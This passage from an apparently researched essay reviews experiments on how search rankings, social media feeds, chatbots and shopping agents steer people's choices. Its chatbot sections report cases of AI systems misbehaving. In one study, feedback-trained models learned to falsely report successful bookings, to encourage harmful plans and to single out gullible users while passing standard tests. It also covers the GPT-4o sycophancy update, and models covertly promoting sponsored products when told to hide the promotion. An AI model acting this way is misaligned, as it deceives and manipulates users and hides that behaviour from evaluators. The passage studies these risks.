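In The Daily Beast's *Could Google Rig the 2016 Election?* (2015), the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Kaiser Fung raised the broader problem that participants may have felt they were supposed to report what they had just read, because the experimenters told them to search and then immediately repeated the question. The bias was also extreme, because strong material for the other candidate appeared only on the fourth and fifth pages. Gelman and Fung still found the results interesting, because all 60 comparisons they counted went in the predicted direction.

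Teams including Epstein have since replicated the effect. In *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017) tested 3,600 people using the 2015 British election and found an effect of 39.0% without a warning. A banner warning of bias reduced this to 22.1%, and labels on each result reduced it to 13.8%. Only alternating the results eliminated the effect. In *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, Epstein and Li (2024) tested people without strong views on artificial intelligence, fracking and the origins of homosexuality, and found increases of 25.0%, 30.9% and 17.8% respectively.

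None of these experiments recorded how people actually voted, and according to the 2015 article, the effect may be temporary. The order of results clearly affects people who know little about a subject. For candidates whom voters already know, the Indian figure of 2 to 4 points is the better estimate, although it comes from a single session with an unusually lopsided list.

### Turning the feed off

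A social media feed has the same position bias as a list of search results, and it also determines which posts a person sees at all. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta changed the feeds of consenting Facebook and Instagram users. In the main experiment, they gave some users a feed with the newest posts first and left others on the usual algorithm (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023, *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*). The experiment lasted three months and had more than 20,000 participants on each platform.

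Guess and colleagues found that people with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. These people also saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, but on Facebook they saw fewer uncivil posts. The researchers detected no effect on political attitudes or on *affective polarisation* (hostility toward the other party and its supporters).

Two companion experiments on Facebook also left attitudes unchanged. One removed reshared posts from the feed, and the other cut the proportion of posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third. The second could rule out effects larger than about 0.12 standard deviations. *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, the Niskanen Center's interview with Guess, concludes from this work that "we may not be able to blame the algorithm" for polarisation.

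Bagchi and colleagues (2024) pointed out that Facebook introduced emergency measures around the election that reduced the amount of untrustworthy news in its ordinary feed. Part of the experiment therefore used a temporarily altered algorithm as its baseline, which may not represent Facebook's feed in other years.

### Engagement against stated preference

A feed may show people things they would rather not see, even if it doesn't change their political attitudes. Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested this on Twitter (now X) in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). In February 2023, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the engagement-based algorithm would have shown each of 806 users. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts each user followed. Each user then rated all the tweets in random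 order.

The tweets that the algorithm picked were more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, both by 0.24 standard deviations. The political tweets it picked expressed more anger, by 0.75 standard deviations, and users felt worse about their opponents after reading them, by 0.17.

Users also said whether they wanted more tweets like each one. They rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher overall, by 0.06, but its political tweets lower, by 0.18. Twitter's own A/B tests had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. For political tweets at least, engagement and stated preference diverged, as they can in the model of the host who keeps refilling the bowl of crisps.

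Milli and colleagues then built a third timeline from the ten tweets that each user had rated highest. It contained less anger and partisan hostility, but mainly because it dropped tweets from the other side and tweets attacking the user's own side. Attacks on the user's opponents were about as common as before. A feed that follows stated preferences could therefore please its users and still show them a narrower range of views. This part of the study was exploratory, and each timeline drew on only about twenty tweets, half of which the engagement algorithm had already selected. Users also rated each tweet immediately after seeing it, so the ratings do not measure lasting changes in attitude.

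### Moving hostile posts

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) measured attitudes after a period of exposure. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American users of X installed an extension that rearranged their feed as it loaded, without help from the company. A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as partisan animosity and support for undemocratic practices, and posts with at least four counted as hostile.

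Users saw their ordinary feed for three days. For the next week, the extension moved hostile posts far down the page for some users and added more of them for others. Each treatment had its own control group. The table shows differences from those controls, with feelings measured on scales from 0 to 100.

| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, including controls | 727 | 529 |
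| Exposure to hostile posts | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth toward the other party, asked in the feed | +3.2 | −2.6 |
| Warmth toward the other party, asked afterwards | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Anger, asked in the feed | −5.1 | +5.1 |

Piccardi and colleagues compare the change of about 2 degrees to three years' growth in partisan hostility in the United States. They could not determine how long the change lasts, because their final survey came only a day after the experiment. By then the effects on emotions were no longer statistically significant. The reranking did not measurably change how often people liked or reposted things or how long they spent on X, though a larger study might have found small differences.

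This result is compatible with the one from Facebook. A chronological feed changes many things at once, and on Facebook it showed people more political content and less incivility. The extension moved only the posts most likely to provoke hostility. The extension experiment shows that a ranking rule can change how people feel about their opponents, but not that the platforms' own algorithms have done so.

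### Recommendations on YouTube

Many critics have accused YouTube of leading viewers down "rabbit holes" of ever more extreme videos. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments with nearly 9,000 people on a site that imitated YouTube, where the researchers controlled the recommendations. Participants watched for an average of 23 minutes before answering questions about their views, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*. Liu and colleagues detected no polarising effect from more partisan recommendations. This result counts against the idea that a short run of slanted videos polarises viewers, but one sitting is a weak test of a process that critics expect to take months.

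A 2024 study used automated accounts to estimate what people would have watched if they had only followed YouTube's recommendations. Brown (2024), in *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content*, reports that one of the researchers, Manoel Ribeiro, told readers on X that they would probably see less radical content that way than by choosing for themselves. This method can measure what a system offers, but not whether it changes people's opinions.

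### Turning the algorithm on

Most participants in the Facebook experiment had used the algorithmic feed for years before researchers switched it off. If the algorithm had already changed their views or the accounts they followed, three months without it might not undo that. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) could test switching the algorithm on as well as off, because X lets people choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed. In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to one or the other for seven weeks. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed before the experiment.

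| | Began on chronological: stayed | Began on chronological: moved to algorithm | Began on algorithm: stayed | Began on algorithm: moved to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |
| Called the investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Had a negative view of Ukraine's president | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
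| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Switching the algorithm on made people's views on policy and current events more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations on a combined index. Switching it off changed the index by only 0.02, and the difference between the two effects is unlikely to be due to chance. Affective polarisation and party loyalty did not change in either case.

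The posts in each feed suggest how this happened. The algorithm showed 20% more conservative posts than the chronological feed and 3% more liberal ones. It also showed 27% more posts from political activists and 58% fewer from news organisations. People who switched to the algorithm began to follow more conservative activists, whose posts would have kept appearing if these users had gone back to the chronological feed. Gauthier and colleagues found that the share of posts from conservative accounts in these users' chronological feeds was 9 percentage points higher than in the feeds of people who had never switched. People who left the algorithm kept following the accounts they had picked up while using it.

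The explanation is plausible but not certain. Users had chosen their original setting, so those who began on the chronological feed may react differently to the same posts. Reweighting the two groups to match on age, education and similar traits did not remove the asymmetry, but the groups could still differ in personality. The effect also seemed to come from Republicans and independents, but the sample was too small to confirm this.

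This result comes closest of all the field results to the lasting influence that the recommender simulations predicted. But the experiment doesn't show that X's software had learned to change users in order to earn more engagement, which was the mechanism in the simulations. A system that favours popular posts, or an owner with political preferences, could produce the same pattern.

### Time that people would rather not spend

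In *Digital Addiction* (2022), the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song studied how long people use their phones and whether they want to use them that long. They recruited about 2,000 Americans with Android phones and recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

Some participants earned money for using these apps less over three weeks, and cut their use by 56 minutes a day. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, they still used the apps for 19 minutes a day less than the control group, which suggests that use is partly habit. Others received no payment but could set themselves daily time limits, which reduced their use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. People without a self-control problem would have had little reason to set such limits.

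Allcott and colleagues fitted an economic model to these results and estimated that self-control problems account for 31% of social media use. The estimate depends on the model, and the experiment did not vary how apps ranked content, so ranking may account for much or little of that use. The result still supports Kleinberg and colleagues' argument that time spent is a poor measure of benefit.

### Small effects and two readings

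One reading of the evidence is that users' own preferences matter more than algorithms. People choose whom to follow and what to click, and studies of YouTube found that viewers often reach extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites. Large experiments substantially changed feeds without changing attitudes, even during a bitter election. Political identities form over decades through family, work and conversation, so it would be surprising if the order of posts shifted them in weeks. On this view, anyone who blames ranking for polarisation needs to show an effect, and an experiment too short to detect one is not evidence that it exists.

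Others answer that the experiments could not have detected the changes that matter most. With 10,000 people in each group, a true effect of 0.03 standard deviations would be statistically significant only a little over half the time. If an effect of that size were added every three months, the total would reach 0.6 standard deviations after five years. The University of St.Gallen suggests in its account of the X experiment that party identity may take far longer to shift than opinions on current issues. But nobody has shown that effects accumulate this way, and the emotional effects in the reranking experiment faded quickly.

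A deeper limitation is that each experiment changed the feeds of only a few people, while most others kept using the algorithm. Politicians, journalists and friends learn which posts do well and write more like them, and those posts also reach users with chronological feeds. If ranking has made everyone's politics equally angrier, the experiment will find no difference between the treatment and control groups. Milli and colleagues make this point about the Facebook experiment and their own audit.

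There is strong evidence that switching off an established feed for a few months doesn't quickly change people's politics. That doesn't mean ranking has no influence, given the results from X and the clear changes in what people saw, whom they followed and how long they stayed. Nearly all the feed evidence comes from the United States, where most voters already have firm party loyalties. The search experiments with Australian and Indian candidates suggest that ranking has more influence where people know less.

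### What a decisive test would need

None of these experiments compared a myopic recommender with a long-horizon one, which is the comparison needed to test the theory of preference shifts. A platform would have to assign users to systems that differ only in their reward or horizon, and include a chronological feed as a reference. It should enrol people when they first join, before any algorithm has influenced whom they follow. Researchers would need records of every post each system showed or passed over, and of every change to the software during the test.

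To capture effects that spread between people, the platform would have to assign whole communities rather than individuals, which requires far more users. Detecting an effect of 0.02 standard deviations with 80% probability takes about 39,000 people per group if each is assigned separately. It takes about 430,000 per group if the platform assigns towns of 1,000 users each and people in the same town resemble one another even slightly (a correlation of 0.01). The communities would also have to be fairly self-contained. Because a popular creator can reach all of them at once, the platform would ideally assign whole countries or language areas.

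The test should last years and include surveys and evidence of what people do away from the platform. At the end, everyone would move to the same neutral feed for several months. Since the feeds would no longer differ, differences in what people sought out would be evidence of a preference shift. To judge whether a shift was welcome, researchers would also have to ask participants at the start what they hoped to get from the platform and what they wanted to avoid.

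## Chatbots and shopping agents as presenters of options, from 2022

Users can scroll down a feed or a page of search results to see lower-ranked items, but a chatbot usually answers in a few sentences and names a few options. People have used chatbots in large numbers since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and many now ask them what to buy or how to settle a quarrel.

Suppose a shop sells 40 kettles and a visitor asks its chatbot which one to get. The chatbot has to decide which kettles to mention, which to put first, how to describe each one and whether to recommend any. If it mentions three, those three are the visitor's choice set. The visitor can judge whether the descriptions sound fair, but can't tell that the chatbot left out a cheaper kettle with better reviews.

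The chatbot can also change the options and descriptions as the visitor replies. Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024), in *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, point out that advertisements and ranked lists can do little of this within a single visit. In their illustration, a customer asks for a leather bag, hears about a slightly more expensive fabric one, mentions a laptop and ends up buying a matching sleeve as well. The conversation may have helped the customer work out what they needed, as examples and explanations did for the sweater shoppers, but it also let the seller's software choose which needs to bring up.

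### What approval rewards

Chatbots learn partly from people's ratings, and a developer can also train one directly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. An answer that pleases a user then earns as much reward as one that helps.

Suppose 2% of an advice chatbot's users are easily led. They approve of 90% of answers that encourage a bad plan and 30% of honest ones. Everyone else approves of 20% of the encouraging answers and 80% of the honest ones.

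| Policy | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 79.0% |
| Encouraging with everyone | 21.4% |
| Encouraging only with the easily led 2% | 80.2% |

The targeted policy scores 1.2 points higher and gives 98% of users honest advice. A system can learn this policy only if something in the conversation distinguishes the other 2% from the rest.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, found that training can produce such policies. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to avoid harmful answers. Other language models played the users and gave the feedback. After each batch of conversations, training made answers with a thumbs-up more likely and those with a thumbs-down less likely.

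In one setting, simulated users wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that only the chatbot could see. Users tended to give bad feedback when told about the error, so the chatbot learned to report that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. In a therapy setting, where users wanted support for plans such as drug use or violence, it learned to encourage those plans. When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, it learned to leave out the drawbacks. These behaviours emerged within a few rounds of training.

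Williams and colleagues then changed the therapy setting so that only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The background descriptions of these users hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the therapist. The trained chatbot encouraged their harmful plans and gave everyone else ordinary advice. It also singled out these users when the descriptions did not mention gullibility, as long as the two groups' descriptions differed in some way.

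The conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, so none of this required a long horizon. When the researchers tried horizons of up to ten steps, training became unstable and the harm did not increase significantly. A single answer was enough to change a user's rating, so even a system that barely looked ahead learned to steer users.

The usual safeguards worked poorly. Adding safety examples did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the chatbot from inventing successful bookings, but the chatbot then more often talked users out of booking. Standard tests for toxicity and *sycophancy* (telling users what they want to hear) often showed no change. After training with the 2% group, the scores matched those of the original model.

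Every user in these experiments was a language model that the researchers had set up to approve of certain answers, and the researchers call one of their settings unrealistic. The results therefore can't be used to estimate how many real people reward bad advice. They do show that a chatbot can learn to give bad advice even when few users reward it, and that average scores can hide this.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

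On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. Users soon noticed a related problem and shared examples of the chatbot praising poor ideas and endorsing bad decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

OpenAI explained the episode in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025). The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. OpenAI believed that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. The update's automated test results had looked good, and users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy and launched the update.

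OpenAI did not publish an experiment that removed the thumbs-up reward while keeping the other changes, so it is uncertain how much the reward contributed to the problem. The company also did not report whether anyone made worse decisions because of the update. But its A/B tests favoured a version that it withdrew within days. As with the pre-ticked warranty, the tests recorded what users did at the time but did not detect what the company later judged harmful. The episode differs from the booking and therapy simulations in that OpenAI reported no targeting of particular users.

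### Advisers with a hidden aim

Several teams have run randomised experiments in which real people took advice from a chatbot with secret instructions. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people imaginary decisions about purchases or personal conflicts. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones, such as an unnecessarily expensive product or blaming oneself for a quarrel. Participants rated the options before and after talking to a chatbot.

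One group's chatbot was instructed to serve the user. A second group's had a hidden aim of promoting a harmful option, and a third group's had the same aim plus a list of established manipulation tactics.

| | Helpful chatbot | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: moved to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Purchases: moved to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
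| Conflicts: moved to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Conflicts: moved to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The summary of the same article gives 35.8% and 62.3% for the first two figures in the top row, which would make the effect on purchases 27 points instead of 33, still a large effect. The list of tactics made no real difference to which options people moved to, so a company would only have to give the chatbot the aim to get this result and would not need expertise in psychology.

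Most participants found the manipulative chatbots helpful. Sabour and colleagues did not ask directly about hidden motives, but after the purchase decisions, 13% of people with the plain hidden-aim chatbot and 29% of those with the tactical one mentioned signs of such motives. For personal conflicts, fewer than 10% did. The choices had no consequences, and groups averaged fewer than 40 people. Because everyone talked to a chatbot, the study compares the effects of good and bad advice but cannot show how people would have chosen without any.

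Werner and colleagues had a GPT-4 shopping assistant steer some participants toward one product and others toward an alternative. They estimate that 36% of participants would have switched products if the assistant had pushed the other way. Like the search engine studies, the experiment compared two opposite pushes, so each push moved about 18% of people if the two were equally strong. About 61% of participants noticed the steering, and the effect was weaker among them but still significant. This purchase was also hypothetical.

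### Sponsored recommendations

In the most realistic test so far, people chose books they expected to receive. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 Americans who read e-books choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495. The software secretly selected a random fifth of the books it displayed to count as sponsored. Some people used an ordinary search page, and others talked to one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

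Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any promotion and, if so, which books were promoted. The detection score in the table is the share of the books they named that were sponsored. People who noticed no promotion scored zero.

| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot with sponsored books first, neutrally described | 26.8% | 3.6% |
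| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time. Neither the chat format alone nor putting the sponsored books first made much difference. Instructing the chatbot to persuade raised the share of people who picked a sponsored book by 34 percentage points over the neutral chatbot, and the five models did not differ significantly.

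The persuasive chatbots used about 67 more words to describe a sponsored book than another book, and far more superlatives. They also attached warnings to the other books or described them flatly. Conversations with more of these warnings were more likely to end in a sponsored choice. The experiment did not control when the models used each tactic, so this link may not be causal, but it suggests that making the other books less appealing matters at least as much as praising the sponsored one. This is hard for users to spot because a lukewarm description looks like an honest opinion.

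Sponsored choices were 5.7 points lower with labels, a difference that chance could explain. But the data are also compatible with a reduction of about 12 points, so they are only weak evidence against labels. The team also recruited the labelled group about two weeks after the unlabelled one. More than half of the people who saw both a warning and labels still chose a sponsored book.

The experiment clearly shows steering, but it is less clear that participants were worse off. When offered a dollar instead of the book, 30% to 39% of each group kept the book, with no significant differences between groups. After learning which books the chatbot had promoted, about 5% of people in the persuasion groups switched from the book to the dollar, compared with about 1% in the search group. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbots created real conviction.

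But people who have just heard a book praised may well keep it, whether or not they will enjoy reading it. The sponsored books were also chosen at random, so they were about as good as the others, and participants did not pay for them. Real sponsors choose what to promote, and the shop may earn most from products that are poor value.

### When the chatbot has no aim

A chatbot without such instructions may not change behaviour. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody.

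Donations averaged £25.80 after the chatbot's advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 without advice, and the differences were not statistically significant. With about 140 people making the decision in each group, the experiment could not rule out that the chatbot lowered donations by as much as £10. People found the chatbot much more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. It also affirmed the person's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers.

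The chatbot's agreeableness may explain why it had so little effect. When the researchers asked the model directly how to split the money, it gave everything to charity all 20 times. In conversation, the amounts it suggested averaged only £36.70, almost the same as those from human advisers. An adviser that moves toward the user's position is unlikely to change the user's mind much, though it can reinforce a bad plan as easily as a good one. The contrast with the sponsored books suggests that a chatbot's instructions matter more than people's trust in it.

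### Suggestions for the next sentence

Writing assistants also present options. As someone types, the assistant shows a possible continuation in grey, and pressing a key accepts it. The suggestion works much like a default. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society (*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, 2023). A third of them wrote alone. The rest received suggestions from GPT-3, which the researchers had set up to argue that social media is either good or bad for society.

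People with an assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue its side in their posts. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. The critical assistant moved people in the other direction, and both shifts were about 0.2 standard deviations.

Paid participants might accept suggestions just to finish sooner. This explains some of the difference in the posts, since the effect was largest among the fastest writers. But people who spent four to six minutes on the task were still affected, and participants wrote 63% of the sentences entirely by themselves. Only 10% of people objected that the assistant's suggestions were unbalanced when the suggestions supported their likely opinion, compared with 30% when they opposed it. Jakesch and colleagues think that people may partly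 have inferred their opinions from what they had just written, which fits the results of the choice blindness experiment with political questions.

A later study by much the same team, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024), found the same kind of shift in two experiments with 2,582 people, most of whom were unaware of the bias. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the team had warned people about the bias, before or after the task, and "nothing helped". These surveys came right after the writing task, so they do not show whether the new opinions lasted.

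### Predicting when people will be swayed

A chatbot could steer people more efficiently if it could predict who will respond to a particular frame or default. Pilli and Nallur (2026), in *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, used six classic decision problems in chatbot conversations with 1,648 people. The chatbot first asked either simple yes-or-no questions or demanding ones that required participants to compare and remember several sets of figures.

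The demanding conversation made two of the three framing effects stronger. In a version of the disease problem, the effect rose from 0.2 to 0.7 standard units. If half of people choose an option under one wording, an effect of 0.2 means that 60% choose it under the other, and an effect of 0.7 means that 83% do. People tended to stick with the existing option in two of three problems, and the type of conversation did not change this tendency. A system that learned by trial and error could therefore find that framing works better late in a tiring conversation.

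Pilli and Nallur then asked language models to predict each person's choice from demographic details and the conversation so far. GPT-4.1 was right between 48% and 76% of the time, depending on the problem. Including the earlier conversation raised its accuracy from 47% to 63% on a problem about public transport and from 62% to 76% on one about investments, but hardly helped on the other problems.

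When the researchers replaced participants' replies with random text, GPT-4.1's accuracy barely changed. The model was evidently relying on the structure of the conversation rather than on what the person said, which falls well short of identifying susceptible individuals. But the replies were about unrelated subjects such as music, and a shopping assistant with months of a customer's history would have more information to use.

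### What developers say their models should do

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish rules for how their models should behave. In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic asks its model Claude not to flatter people or encourage use and reliance that don't benefit them. Claude should change people's minds only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument, and should not exploit psychological weaknesses. If Claude would not be comfortable telling a person how it is influencing them, that is a warning sign. Businesses that build products on Claude may restrict what it does but may not turn it against their users' basic interests.

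OpenAI's Model Spec forbids a model from steering users to serve the model's own agenda, including through selective emphasis or omission. OpenAI also bars its models from treating the company's revenue as a goal in itself and tells them not to be sycophantic.

Advertising puts pressure on these rules. According to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026 and within six weeks was reportedly earning money from them at a rate of about $100 million a year. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Microsoft both promise to keep sponsored content separate from answers and not let it influence them. Anthropic said in February 2026 that it would keep Claude free of advertisements. In the economic model in *Monetizing Intelligence*, a cap on advertising improves answers directly but reduces the revenue that pays for better ones, so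 a stricter cap doesn't always leave users better off.

The experiments suggest that the developers' rules have limited effect once another business writes the instructions. Both GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 promoted random books when Salvi and colleagues told them to. The models seldom invented facts, which fits the developers' rules on honesty, and a shop that promotes some of its stock doesn't necessarily break any rule. Instructions to hide the promotion are harder to reconcile with Anthropic's warning sign about disclosure, yet the models followed them well enough to halve the detection score. A promise to keep advertisements out of ChatGPT's answers doesn't cover a retailer that builds its own assistant on an OpenAI model.

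*Just Ask for a Table* repeats an earlier experiment by Wu and colleagues, who gave 23 models a mild instruction to favour a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. Most of the models recommended it. The new study got similar results with 12 models, but it also found that the sponsored recommendations nearly disappeared when the user asked for a comparison table, a request of about thirty tokens (word fragments). One likely reason is that a table has to show both prices side by side. No people took part in either experiment, so it is unclear how many would think to ask for a table. A table also doesn't help when the chatbot leaves out an option altogether.

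### When the agent does the choosing

A *shopping agent* goes beyond a chatbot's advice by reading web pages, clicking on them, and drawing up a shortlist or completing the purchase for its user. The shop's choice architecture then affects the agent, and the user may see only the result.

Cherep and colleagues tested language models on a game in which players uncover values in a table before choosing an option, much like Callaway and colleagues' gambling task. In *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (2025), they report that defaults, suggestions and highlighting affected the models far more than people. Some models paid to uncover too much information, and others chose without uncovering any. Asking the models to reason step by step changed their choices but did not eliminate the sensitivity. In a later experiment on a mock shopping site, the same group found that prices, ratings and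 persuasive messages strongly shifted agents' choices.

Agents also have position bias, though not always the same as people's. Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, shuffled the products on a mock shopping page. All the models favoured the top row, but the column they favoured varied by model. A position that helps a seller with one model could therefore be a poor one with another. The models also tended to avoid products tagged "sponsored" and to favour those endorsed by the platform.

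Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026), in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, tested whether more reasoning protects agents from nudges. They sent 3,600 agents, built on six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, to a simulated grocery shop. Each agent chose between two products in each of six categories. Some versions of the shop preselected one product, and others showed a message that other shoppers preferred it. Half the agents ran with reasoning switched off and half with it set to high.

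| Share choosing the target product | No reasoning | High reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No nudge | about 50% | about 50% |
| Preselected | 92% | 86% |
| Preferred by other shoppers | 96% | 98% |

Both nudges affected every model, and the agents responded more than the people in the experiment this one was based on. On average, more reasoning made agents slightly less likely to keep the default but slightly more likely to follow the crowd, though the effects varied widely between models. In Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, reasoning cut acceptance of the default from 84% to 48%, which is about chance. In GPT-5.4-mini, it raised agreement with other shoppers from 91% to 99%.

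If an agent knows little else about two similar products, popularity is reasonable evidence of quality, and an agent that spends longer reasoning may give it more weight for that reason. A preselected box gives an agent much less reason to choose a product than popularity does. But a shop can invent a message about popularity, as many did in the survey of dark patterns. The experiment doesn't show how much the nudges would affect an agent with firm instructions, such as to buy the cheapest decaffeinated coffee.

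### Web pages that adapt to agents

Sellers who learn what AI agents respond to can rewrite their pages to influence them. Frey and Ethayarajh use the term *mecha-nudge* for a change in presentation that systematically influences AI agents without making the page noticeably worse for people. The change can be deliberate or accidental. For example, a phrase such as "high customer satisfaction" may sway an agent but have little effect on a person who is already reading the reviews.

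To look for mecha-nudges, Frey and Ethayarajh used more than six million product listings from Etsy, a marketplace for independent sellers. They had one language model select or pass over each listing, and trained another to predict its choice from the text. They measured, in bits, how much the text improved the prediction. Suppose the first model selects half of all listings. Without the text, the best prediction gives the right answer a probability of 50%, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. If the text raises that probability to 80%, 0.32 bits remain, so the text has supplied 0.68 bits.

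After ChatGPT's release, this measure rose by 0.143 bits, more than 40% of the largest increase possible. A study with human readers found little or no change in how useful the listings were to them. Listings with more of this information also tended to have more reviews, a rough sign of sales, but only after ChatGPT's release.

The measure captures how predictable the agent's decision is, not whether it favours the seller. The study also does not show that sellers were targeting agents, since they may have copied successful listings or had other reasons to write differently. Frey and Ethayarajh's checks indicate that sellers' use of AI to write listings does not fully explain the increase. The increase is early evidence that shop pages are changing in ways that affect machines more than people.

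### Will agents protect their users?

In *Will AI stop us getting ripped off?*, the economist Lionel Page (2026) expects AI to help consumers search, understand what they are buying and defend themselves when something goes wrong. Much of what firms gain from customers depends on customers' limited time and attention. Page describes a journalist who subscribed to a newspaper online, found that he could cancel only by telephone, and kept paying until a thief stole his credit card and he had to cancel the card. Page also cites a study of 48,154 visitors to software companies' websites, in which at most 0.2% of potential buyers opened the licence agreement for at least a second.

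Agents should be good at countering these tricks. The extra click that worked so well on people in the cookie banner experiment takes an agent almost no effort. An agent can also read twenty pages of terms, add fees to the price before comparing shops, and check whether a countdown timer restarts. If agents made comparison easy for enough customers, shops would gain less from hiding information, and even people without agents might benefit.

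The evidence on defaults and popularity messages limits this argument but does not refute it. An agent can ignore these cues without effort, but most of the agents followed them. Developers can retrain a model when they find a weakness, but nobody can retrain human shoppers. Until the model is retrained, everyone who uses it shares the weakness, and a seller who finds it can exploit them all with the same page.

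The protection also depends on who controls the agent. The book experiment used assistants that worked for the seller while appearing to help the buyer. The developer of an agent that buyers pay for has less reason to favour a sponsor, but may still take a commission on sales. A fair test would randomly assign shoppers to use an agent or shop alone, then compare what they paid and how satisfied they were months later. It would need to use shops that have already had time to adapt to agents.

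A shop could adapt to shopping agents without knowing which visitors they are. If many visitors are agents, and nearly all of those agents follow a message about what other shoppers prefer, an ordinary A/B test will favour the message. The shop will then show it to everyone, including people who still choose for themselves.

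## When steering becomes manipulation: the ethical debate from 2003

A shop that shows all its customers the message that sells best is steering them, but not necessarily wronging them. Economists, lawyers and philosophers have argued since 2003 about when steering becomes manipulation. The early debate was about cafeterias and pension forms whose designers meant well, but much of it also applies to software trained to raise sales.

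### An arrangement nobody can avoid

In *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron*, Sunstein and Thaler (2003) argued for *libertarian paternalism*, the view that institutions may steer people toward what is good for them as long as people remain free to choose otherwise. Their example is the director of a cafeteria whose customers take more of whatever comes first in the line. She could arrange the food to make customers best off, arrange it at random, try to make them as obese as possible, or give them what they would choose on their own.

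Sunstein and Thaler think nobody would advocate arranging a cafeteria's food at random or to make customers fatter. If customers' choices depend on the order of the food, there may be nothing they would choose on their own, so giving them that may be impossible, however respectful it sounds. The remaining option is the order that is best for them. In *Nudge*, five years later, Thaler and Sunstein said the aim is to make choosers better off "as judged by themselves".

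The argument relies on two meanings of paternalism. Sunstein and Thaler define a policy as paternalistic if it attempts to influence people's choices in a way that will make them better off. When they call paternalism unavoidable, however, they mean only that somebody's arrangement of the options will affect what people choose, which is true even if nobody attempts to influence them. If the director shuffled the dishes every morning, the order would still affect what people chose for lunch, but she wouldn't be attempting to influence them.

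Random order also has more advocates than Sunstein and Thaler suggest. California randomizes the order of candidates on its ballots, and few Californians would want an official to put the best candidate first instead.

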